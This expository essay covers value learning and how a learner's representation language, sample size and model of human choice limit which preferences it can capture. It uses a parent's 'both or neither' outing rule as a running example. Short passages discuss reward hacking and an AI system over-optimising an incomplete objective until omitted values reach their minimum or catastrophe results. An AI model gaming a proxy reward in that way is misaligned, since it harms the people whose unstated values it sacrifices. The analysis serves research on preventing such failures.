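# How the choice of representation language limits which human values a learner can capture

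## What a representation language is and how a preference can fall outside it

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what a person wants from evidence about that person. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of evidence: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of bad behaviour, descriptions that attach a value to a kind of situation, and comparisons between two such descriptions. From each they trained the same kind of object, a reward function, which gives every combination of situation and action a number that is higher the more the person wants it. A learning agent then looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

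To infer a reward function from evidence, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that a person picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises this assumption. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same pattern to comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and language, treating each as a choice from a set of things the person could have done or said instead. The learner then favours the candidate reward functions that make the observed choices more probable.

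A learner's representation language is the vocabulary and combination rules it uses to form hypotheses about what a person prefers. The learner can consider only the hypotheses this language can express, which together make up its hypothesis space. If none of them matches what the person prefers, the preference is inexpressible for that learner, however much data it receives.

Most of this research uses preferences, which are comparisons between outcomes, as a stand-in for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences omit much of that content. Preferences are still a sensible starting point, because anyone can check a hypothesis about them against what the person chooses.

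Suppose a parent decides whether each of two children, Ana and Ben, gets an outing, and cares only that both go or neither does. Of the four possible situations, the parent is equally content with "both" and "neither", and dislikes the two in which one child goes alone.

### Vocabulary, grammar and grounding

The vocabulary of a language is its stock of basic features or predicates. For the parent it could hold just two: *a*, which is 1 if Ana goes and 0 if not, and *b*, the same for Ben. The grammar is the set of rules for combining them. Four common notations, each with a different grammar, can all state what the parent wants:

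| Notation | The parent's preference |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | score = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab* |
| Logical rules | acceptable(D) ← goes(ana, D), goes(ben, D) |
| | acceptable(D) ← not goes(ana, D), not goes(ben, D) |
| Short program | `return a == b` |
| English criterion | "Both children get the outing, or neither does." |

The score is 1 when both or neither go and 0 otherwise. The logical rules follow the style of inductive logic programming, a method that learns such rules from examples. In the rules, D stands for any day and a comma means "and". *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces the method with a rule of the same form, under which a person is happy if they build lego for a living and enjoy lego.

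Grounding is the link between a symbol and the observations that make it true. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simplified version of the game Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder and the user wants it to stay out of a storage area. The agent works from images, so the concept "in the storage area" has to be a classifier, a program that takes an image and outputs true or false. If the concept is missing from the vocabulary, the paper's system, PRESCA, shows the user a series of game states, and the user labels whether the concept holds in each. PRESCA then trains a classifier on these labels and adds it to the vocabulary for later users.

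The parent's *b* needs something similar, perhaps a calendar entry or a ticket. If Ben goes out with a grandmother who keeps no calendar, *b* stays at 0 that day, and even a perfectly worded rule gives the wrong result. The English criterion has the same problem, though it is harder to see, because whoever or whatever applies it must still decide what counts as an outing.

### Three gaps

A vocabulary gap exists when the language lacks a concept needed to express the preference. Suppose the system records whether Ana goes, the cost of the trip and the weather, but nothing about Ben. If two days have the same cost and weather, "both go" and "only Ana goes" have identical descriptions, so every hypothesis must give them the same score. A richer grammar would not help, because it could only combine the same recorded features.

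A grammar gap exists when a language has the necessary concepts but its rules cannot combine them in the way the preference requires. Suppose a system has both *a* and *b* but allows only a separate weight for each, so that every hypothesis has the form *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. The scores for "both" and "neither" then add up to 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂, and so do the scores for "only Ana" and "only Ben". The parent's preference requires the first total to be larger, so no choice of weights can represent it. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) proves the general version for languages in which a person attaches numbers to logical formulas and the value of an outcome is the sum of the numbers on the formulas it satisfies. If the only formulas allowed are single facts and their negations, the language can express the additive utility functions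 and no others. If the language also allows "and", the parent can express this preference by putting a weight of 1 on "Ana goes and Ben goes" and another 1 on "Ana stays and Ben stays".

Ordinary ballots can have this gap too. In *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) imagine five residents voting on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and the fifth wants both. The first four all rank building both last. If the ballot asks about each facility separately and residents vote according to their favourite outcome, the pool and the court each win three to two. The town then builds both, the worst result for four of the five, who had no way to say on the ballot that they wanted one facility but not both.

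The last kind, a length gap, is less absolute, because the language can state the preference, but only at a length the learner will not reach. Suppose the parent holds to the same rule over 20 outings, and the learner's language consists of lists of acceptable records. Each outing has two acceptable outcomes, so the list needs 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576. A program with a loop needs one line: `all(a[i] == b[i] for i in range(20))`. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives the same figure for listing a person's valuation of every possible bundle of 20 goods, and concludes that any practical system has to fix a more compact language. The choice of compact language also matters. Chevaleyre and colleagues compare two ways of writing auction bids. Stating that a bundle is worth the number of items in it takes about one bid per item if bids can add up, but exponentially many if bids exclude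 one another. A learner that tries short hypotheses first and stops after an hour will never reach a statement that long.

Whether a preference is excluded by vocabulary, grammar or length depends partly on how the language is designed. A system limited to separate weights could represent the parent's preference if someone added the feature "exactly one child goes" and gave it a negative weight. PRESCA would need the same repair, because its basic version accepts only preferences of the form "avoid states where this concept is true". The user would teach it the combined concept by labelling examples. This extends the vocabulary instead of the grammar, but someone still has to notice that the concept is missing. Uckelman and colleagues define some of their languages by a cap on the length of a formula. Once a designer writes such a cap into the language, the grammar excludes preferences that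 were previously just too long.

### Noise, missing hypotheses and ties

A learner can misjudge the parent's preferences for reasons unrelated to its language. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates three sources of uncertainty in a prediction: randomness in the outcome, a hypothesis space that may lack the best predictor, and too little data to find the best hypothesis in that space.

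If a tired parent slips at random one time in ten, the right hypothesis looks wrong one time in ten. It is still the best hypothesis available, and more data will confirm it. But a missing concept can produce records that look just as random. Suppose the system has no feature for Ben, and Ben is out on half the days. The parent then approves of Ana's outings half the time, for no reason that the system can detect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same situation with two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate cleanly once a second feature is added. They conclude that what counts as noise depends on the setting in which the learner works. They add that a model with more features generally needs more data.

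A learner can mistake a grammar gap for noise in the same way. Suppose the parent answers four comparisons without error, preferring "both" to "only Ana" and to "only Ben", and "neither" to each of them. The learner fits separate weights for Ana and Ben using the exponential choice rule given earlier. Two of the answers push the weights up and the other two push them down equally, so the best fit is zero for both weights, however many times the parent gives the same four answers. The learner therefore models a consistent parent as one who does not care and answers at random.

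Tracking uncertainty does not by itself solve this. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Dragan (2018) points out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot away because she wants it to keep its distance. The robot's hypotheses cannot represent distance from her, so it treats the push as evidence about something else and changes its objective in a way she did not intend.

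A separate problem arises when several hypotheses fit the same answers. Say the parent has approved of both children going and disapproved of Ana going alone. Four rules over *a* and *b* fit those two answers: both must go; Ben must go; Ana must not go without Ben; both or neither. The set of hypotheses that still fit is called the version space, and here two more answers, about "neither" and "only Ben", shrink it to one. Other ties remain however much data the learner has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even preferring simple explanations cannot rule out the possibility that a person consistently acts against their own preferences. A parent who secretly wanted unequal treatment and always chose the opposite would leave the same record as the parent in the example. The true hypothesis is already in the space in that case, so picking it out requires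 an assumption about how people choose rather than a richer language.

### What it means to capture a preference

Whether a hypothesis is good enough depends on its use. For example, the hypothesis *a* + *b*, under which having more children out is always better, is wrong about the parent's preference but does well in some conditions.

If capturing a preference means predicting choices, *a* + *b* may succeed completely. Suppose every invitation so far was for both children, and the parent chose each time between sending both and sending one. Then the hypothesis predicts every choice. Much of current practice starts with prediction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common procedure of fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of alternatives and then inferring a reward function from the network.

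Ranking all the options is harder. The parent has a definite preference in four pairs of situations, and *a* + *b* orders two of them correctly. People who train language models usually judge a reward model by this kind of accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks as people do.

The most demanding use is to hand the hypothesis to a system that maximises it. With plenty of tickets, maximising *a* + *b* sends both children, and the parent is content. With one ticket left, it sends one child, which the parent dislikes, when keeping both at home would have been fine. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a stand-in reward as hackable if there is any pair of policies (ways of behaving) where one scores higher on the stand-in and the other scores higher on the true reward. By that definition, *a* + *b* was already hackable when tickets were plentiful, but maximising it led to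 a bad outcome only when they ran short.

The damage done by optimising an objective that omits something a person values depends on whether the omitted thing competes for resources with what the objective includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which share limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose objective includes two of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being). Whichever two it includes, the person's total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The theorem assumes that more of each attribute is always better, which is not true of the parent, so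 it supports a general worry about omissions more than a prediction about this household. A hypothesis that is good enough for a weak optimiser may also not be good enough for a strong one. Marklund and colleagues show that, under the conditions they set, random or simple behaviour stays safe, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

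*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect ranking does not guarantee good results from training. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model is likely to produce, training on it can be extremely slow, even when it ranks every pair correctly. A richer language would not fix this, because the problem is that the differences between scores are too small.

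### Why anyone restricts the language

Designers have three practical reasons to choose a language that can't state everything, even though it may miss preferences in the ways described above.

A learner with a smaller hypothesis space needs fewer examples, but this helps only if the space still contains the right answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a learner that assumes the positive points on a plane lie inside a rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, a few labelled points are enough to classify some new ones. If the rectangle can be tilted, the same points aren't enough to classify any of the new points in their picture. Cropper and Dumančić report that inductive logic programming can often learn from a single example. They also point to a related technique in Microsoft Excel that learns to transform text from a user's examples, where users can't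 be expected to provide thousands.

Restricting the language also speeds up search. Without restrictions, the space of logic programs is infinite. Cropper and Dumančić call the restrictions a user places on it the language bias, and note that too weak a bias makes the search intractable, while too strong a bias risks excluding a good solution. Using a learned preference also takes less computation. In the languages that Uckelman and colleagues compare, checking whether any outcome reaches a given level of utility takes time proportional to the size of the input in the easiest cases and is NP-complete in the hardest, which means that no polynomial-time method is known.

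People can also read a short hypothesis. A parent can confirm or object to `a == b`, or the English sentence, but can't do this with the weights of a neural network. A network does have a very large hypothesis space, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it safe to assume that this space contains the best predictor or something close to it. That assumption covers combinations of the inputs the network receives. Given enough data, a network would therefore handle the parent's both-or-neither pattern, but if its inputs don't include Ben, it has the same vocabulary gap as the simplest weighted sum.

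Chevaleyre and colleagues suggest that a designer should ideally aim for a language that can express all the preferences of interest and no others. For the parent's preferences, the designer would have to know before learning starts that the two children's outings matter jointly.

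## Learning theory: what a small language saves and the error it cannot remove

A designer who does not know this in advance could choose a language broad enough to cover every way the outings might interact. The designer could use learning theory to work out how many extra examples that would take.

Suppose the system records ten yes/no predicates about each day, including *a* and *b*, and the parent labels days as acceptable or not. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner should find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future days. Mohri proves in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* how many labelled days are enough when the hypothesis space *H* is finite.

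Take a rule whose true error is above ε. The chance that it agrees with the parent on one random day is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees on *m* independent days is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* labels is at most |*H*| · exp(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for *m* gives

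*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, a rule that fits all of them is probably a good one.

Conjunctions, which are lists of requirements joined by "and", such as "Ana goes and it is not raining", form a small language. A conjunction can require yes, no or nothing for each predicate, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions of *n* predicates (Vempala, 2023, *PAC Learning*). Ten predicates give 59,049 conjunctions, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 140 examples. The most general language has a rule for every way of accepting or rejecting the 1,024 possible records, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and raises the bound to 7,128 examples.

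Both figures are sufficient, but fewer examples may be enough, because the bound counts every hypothesis separately and many may be nearly identical. Suppose the parent accepts any difference in spending between the children up to some limit, and the language offers a million possible limits. The bound gives 169 examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) contains a direct argument that 37 are enough, since the learner only needs examples close to the limit on either side. The book also shows that the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of records that hypotheses in the language can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for spending limits and 1,024 for the fully general language.

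With the general language, a learner therefore needs more than 512 examples to guarantee that it meets the target set above. After 512 examples, at least half of the records may never have come up, and the language contains a rule for every way of labelling them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learner there is then some rule and some distribution of days on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of being wrong at least an eighth of the time. The same argument underlies their no-free-lunch theorem, which has counterparts in program synthesis.

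### The price of a missing word

The 140-example guarantee applies only if some conjunction is right, and "both or neither" is not a conjunction. If the four cases are equally likely, the learner's best options are "Ana goes and Ben goes", which wrongly rejects the days when neither goes, and "Ana stays and Ben stays", which wrongly rejects the days when both go. Either one errs on 25% of days, however many days the parent labels.

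The standard algorithm does worse. It starts with every possible requirement and crosses out any that an acceptable day violates. It crosses out "Ana stays" and "Ben stays" after an acceptable day with both children, and "Ana goes" and "Ben goes" after one with neither. It soon crosses out the requirements on the other predicates too. With no requirements left, the learner accepts every day and is wrong on half of them.

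According to lecture notes from Princeton University, the bound covers any rule that fits all the examples, however the learner found it. It stops applying here after enough days, because no conjunction fits them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a weaker guarantee for this case. With 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ)/ε² examples, the learner comes within ε of the best rule in its language. For the ten-predicate conjunctions, that means about 2,935 examples guarantee an error of no more than 35%.

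Adding an eleventh predicate, "same for both", fixes the problem. The right rule is now a conjunction with one requirement, and the bound rises from 140 to 151. The same formula gives the price of other repairs:

| Language | Hypotheses | Examples that suffice | Can state "both or neither"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 10 predicates | 3¹⁰ | 140 | No |
| The same, plus "same for both" | 3¹¹ | 151 | Yes |
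| Two conjunctions joined by "or" | at most 3²⁰ | 250 | Yes |
| Conjunctions, plus "same" for all 45 pairs of predicates | 3⁵⁵ | 635 | Yes |
| Any number of one- or two-part "or" clauses joined by "and" | at most 2²⁰⁰ | 1,417 | Yes |
| Every Boolean rule | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 7,128 | Yes |

Adding the right term to the language requires very little extra data. A designer who suspects that some pair of predicates matters jointly, but doesn't know which, can add all 45 comparisons with less than a tenth of the data that full generality would require. None of these repairs helps if the system records nothing about Ben.

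A smaller language can need fewer examples and still be harder to learn in, because finding a rule may take more computation. Mohri notes that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, finding a rule made of a fixed number of conjunctions joined by "or" becomes intractable as the number of predicates grows. Every such rule can also be written as "or" clauses joined by "and", and that larger language has a fast learning algorithm, which applies the crossing-out method to clauses. For the parent, moving from the third row of the table to the fifth means a larger sample but an easier search.

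### Two kinds of error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the hypothesis space. The estimation error is the additional error that results when the learner has too few examples to find that best hypothesis. More data reduces only the estimation error. A larger hypothesis space can reduce the approximation error, but it tends to increase the estimation error.

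Suppose all 1,024 records are equally likely, and a learner with the general language memorises the labels it has seen and tosses a coin for the rest. After 140 examples it is wrong on about 44% of days, compared with 25% for the best conjunction. It matches the conjunction at around 710 examples and reaches 10% at around 1,650. A designer who expects a few hundred labels might therefore reasonably prefer the conjunctions, even knowing that they can't express the rule. Adding "same for both" to the vocabulary would let a conjunction express the rule, so the designer wouldn't have to choose between a small language and an accurate one.

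Approximation error as they define it also includes noise. When the tired parent makes a mistake one time in ten, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and the best conjunction disagrees with 30%. A designer who sees only the 30% cannot tell how much of it a better language would remove.

The approximation error also depends on how often each kind of day occurs. If both children stay home on one day in a hundred, the rule "Ana goes and Ben goes" is wrong on only 1% of days, though it is no closer to what the parent wants.

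### Excluding a hypothesis or making it unlikely

A learner can avoid overfitting without excluding complicated rules. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues against any hard restriction on the hypothesis space, and recommends keeping it flexible while preferring some solutions over others.

Description length is one way to set such a preference. Write each rule in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a rule of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). The proof above divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules. If each rule gets the share δ · 2^(−ℓ) instead, the shares still add up to no more than δ, and the number of examples for a particular rule becomes

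*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

A rule with a 30-bit code now needs 238 examples, although the language still contains every Boolean rule. Most of those rules have no short code and need 7,000 examples or more. A learner can therefore use the general language with few examples if the parent's rule happens to be short in the chosen code.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a similar result for a Bayesian learner that predicts one observation at a time by averaging its hypotheses, each weighted by its prior and its past success. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight *w* by at most −log *w*, because the average is never smaller than *w* times that hypothesis's prediction. For the 30-bit rule, the extra loss is at most 30 bits however long the learner runs, where one bit is the loss from assigning probability 1/2 to something that then happens.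 The extra loss is therefore limited for a hypothesis with a low prior, but not for an excluded one, whose prior weight is zero.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to average over every hypothesis that a computer can calculate, but no computer can run the resulting learner. Sterkenburg presents an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any learner a computer can run misses some pattern that a program could generate. For any such learner, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the learner gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the learner never learns to predict it. The sequence is contrived, though, and there's no particular reason to think that any human value resembles it.

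The more practical difficulty is that description length depends on the language doing the describing. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defines the complexity of an output as the length of the shortest program that produces it *under a fixed language*. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two universal programming languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

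*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_V(*x*) + *c*.

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program for *x* in each language. This holds because we can write an interpreter for V in U once and put it in front of any program written in V. The constant is the length of that interpreter, which doesn't depend on *x*.

The choice of language matters when data is limited. With unlimited data it roughly doesn't, since a fixed number of bits eventually becomes negligible. Suppose the parent's rule takes 10 bits in a language that has "same for both" as a built-in word, and 70 bits in one that has to spell out the definition. By the formula above, the first needs 100 examples and the second needs 516, which is more days than most parents will label. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that one can make the probability of a given function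 under a simplicity prior as large or as small as one likes by choosing the universal machine.

A soft preference for simplicity seems to work well in ordinary machine learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that flexible models with a penalty on complexity can solve problems at a variety of sample sizes, which is a good reason to avoid needless hard limits on the grammar. Whether the penalty helps with people's values depends on whether those values have short descriptions in the system's language, which the result doesn't settle.

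### Growing confident in the wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian learner with the wrong language generally does not stay unsure. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, its belief gathers around the available hypotheses closest to the truth. The paper measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth.

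Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions and assumes that the parent's labels follow one of them nine times out of ten. In fact, the parent always follows "both or neither". Over 100 days, both children go on 30, neither on 20, and one alone on 50. "Ana goes and Ben goes" is wrong on 20 of these days and "Ana stays and Ben stays" on 30. Each day when only one rule is right multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and the first rule has ten more such days than the second. If the learner started out indifferent between them, it now favours the first by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though that rule is wrong on a fifth of all days.

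The learner may never settle on one hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proves that under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that may have more than one member, and gives an example in which it never converges within that set. The same can happen with the parent. If "both" and "neither" days are equally common, the two rules are equally close to the truth, and the odds between them depend only on how many more days of one kind have occurred so far. That difference wanders like the score in a long game of coin tossing, so the learner will sometimes be nearly certain of one rule and sometimes of the other.

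An equal mixture of the two rules would predict better than either, with an average loss of 0.58 bits per label compared with 0.94 for each rule alone. It gives even odds on "both" and "neither" days. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a non-Bayesian agent whose predictions converge to the closest mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single hypothesis. Mixing makes the learner less overconfident, but it still can't tell the parent's good days from the bad ones with any certainty.

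Even when the language contains the right hypothesis, a learner can infer the wrong values if it is wrong about how people choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, bigger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, with the true reward always among the robot's hypotheses, the robot tended to become overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many, provided that the best option was open to the person in both cases. The median loss in performance was zero, but in the worst cases the robot updated strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

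More data doesn't correct a wrong model of behaviour. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses learners that have such a model and unlimited data. The exponential choice rule tolerates at least moderate errors, while the assumption that people choose perfectly is highly sensitive to them. None of the three standard models tolerates a mistake about how heavily the person discounts the future. For the parent, then, both the language and the account of how labels are produced have to be right. Some robots test whether any of their hypotheses explains a person's behaviour well, which can reveal a problem without showing which of the two is wrong.

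### Optimising an objective with something missing

The error rates so far are averages over ordinary days. They may reveal little about a system that maximises a learned objective, because its actions affect which situations arise. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, which can end up in four states. People rate these states 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's objective matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1. It is wrong on one case in four, as is the best conjunction in the parent's example. Maximising the railway objective causes the crash, because it rates the worst outcome highest. Maximising "Ana goes and Ben goes" when there are enough tickets still leads to something the parent likes, because that conjunction's only error is to underrate a good outcome.

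They prove that if people rate no state as perfect, any tolerance loose enough to allow an error on one state also allows an objective of this disastrous kind. They do not show how often such an objective would get through.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns a more systematic error, an objective that omits some of the attributes a person cares about. In their model, each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a continuous cost function that increases with every attribute determines which states are feasible. The robot's objective increases with each attribute it includes.

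Omitted attributes end at their minimum. If one were higher in the robot's final state, the robot could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on an included one, so the state would not be final.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this first step requires only that the robot's objective rise with the attributes it includes. People don't always have to want more of each attribute, so the step applies to the parent too. Say the family has 20 tickets for the year and the robot's objective counts only Ana's outings. Ana gets all 20 and Ben gets none, the worst possible split for a parent who wants equal treatment.

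Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask when this makes the person worse off without limit. Their answer depends on compactness, the condition that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or bad. They prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete objective and every level of utility, optimisation eventually pushes the person down to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements make compactness more likely.

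NeurIPS reviewers wondered how far Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to real settings, and Neth gives two reasons for doubt. The first concerns the phrase "far enough". Neth imagines a person who values happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, where neither can go below zero and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximises only happiness ends at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the robot starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The outcome gets no worse than this because beauty cannot go below zero. The second reason is that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimisation can clearly do harm when such a limit exists.

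Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When this holds, maximising the incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance is much more plausible than the condition it replaces, but it isn't necessary for harm. The parent's preferences violate it, because a year in which neither child goes anywhere is as good as a year of equal outings, yet the robot still ends at the worst split. Neth also stresses that these are long-run results. Predicting how soon the harm arrives requires further assumptions about how the robot searches.

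An objective that includes every attribute people care about can still cause harm. Cross and colleagues consider objectives that rise with all of these attributes and differ only in how they trade them off. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Some objective of this kind can drive human value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state is that bad. Here too, the result shows that a harmful objective exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Estimating that likelihood would require a prior over objectives, and a simplicity prior brings back the problem of choosing a universal machine.

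Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person can keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. Under their assumptions, combining the two leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring attributes that were omitted because they were too hard to measure. For example, a parent whose system records nothing about Ben can't ask it to hold Ben's outings constant. Neth makes the more modest suggestion of optimising for a while and stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving and a system that lets people switch it off.

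## Proofs that particular formal languages leave preferences out

Learning theory studies how well a learner can do within a given hypothesis space. Showing that a language cannot express a particular preference requires a proof about that language, and some of these proofs are very short.

Suppose the parent chooses swimming (1) or climbing (2) for each child, and write (1,2) for swimming for Ana and climbing for Ben. An additive score gives Ana's option a number *f*, gives Ben's option a number *g*, and adds them. The parent wants the children treated alike, so (1,1) must score higher than (1,2), and (2,2) must score higher than (2,1). Ana's option is the same within each pair, so the first comparison requires *g*(1) > *g*(2) and the second requires *g*(2) > *g*(1). No numbers satisfy both conditions, so no additive score can represent the preference for equal treatment, just as the separate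 weights for Ana and Ben could not earlier.

The proof uses only two of the parent's comparisons and assumes nothing about how the learner finds the numbers. It fails if *g* is allowed to depend on Ana's option.

Additive scores are still in use. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process in which non-experts turn a task's objectives into measurable outcome variables and fit a weight to each one. The parent could use this process only if at least one variable compared the two children.

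### Rewards that depend only on the current step

A reinforcement learning system's objective is usually a Markov reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the expected total of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a constant discount factor γ per step. This is an additive score spread over time, so the same proof applies. Suppose the parent decides about Ana on Saturday and about Ben on Sunday, and Sunday's state doesn't record what Ana did. Sunday's reward would have to be higher for sending Ben if Ana went and for keeping him home if she didn't, but it can't depend on what Ana did.

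In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that some combination of task and environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. In one example, there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. Another task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

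The result depends partly on what it means to express a task. The strict definition requires all acceptable policies to tie for best, while a looser one requires only that each of them beat every unacceptable policy. For example, a more relaxed parent might accept any weekend on which at least one child goes out. Under the strict definition, "both", "only Ana" and "only Ben" must tie, so each child's outing has to be worth nothing, and the unacceptable "neither" ties with them too. Under the looser definition, one point per outing works. The proof above shows that equal treatment can't be expressed under either definition.

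A designer can check for this before training with a test from Abel and colleagues, which runs in polynomial time and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The test first calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its discounted visits multiplied by the reward, so the requirements become linear equations and inequalities. A linear program then finds the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest possible margin. For the parent, that margin is zero, so the test reports that no suitable reward exists. The test requires that rewards can be any real number. If the designer must choose them from a finite list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

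Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions. But a random set of policies is a poor model of what a person wants, so these results don't estimate the share of human preferences that a Markov reward can't express.

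### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate examine three families of objectives that people might plausibly hold. In the first, an agent ranks policies by a rule that combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards.

A weighted sum of the children's rewards can't represent a parent who judges a year by how the worse-off child did. Suppose there are 20 tickets, and one policy gives them all to Ana, another gives them all to Ben, and a third gives each child ten. The parent prefers the equal split because the worse-off child gets ten tickets instead of none. Ignoring discounting, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ give the three policies scores of 20*w*₁, 20*w*₂ and 10*w*₁ + 10*w*₂. The last score is the average of the other two,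 so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, a single reward also can't represent rules that put one reward strictly before another, count how many targets a policy meets, or maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold.

Risk aversion is also hard to express with a Markov reward. Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, which makes each extra point count for less. With a square root, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward's totals can equal such a function of another reward's totals. The value of one more point depends on how many the agent already has, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the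 state records it. The theorem requires the totals to match on every conceivable trajectory, so a suitable reward may still exist for a particular environment, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail to construct it.

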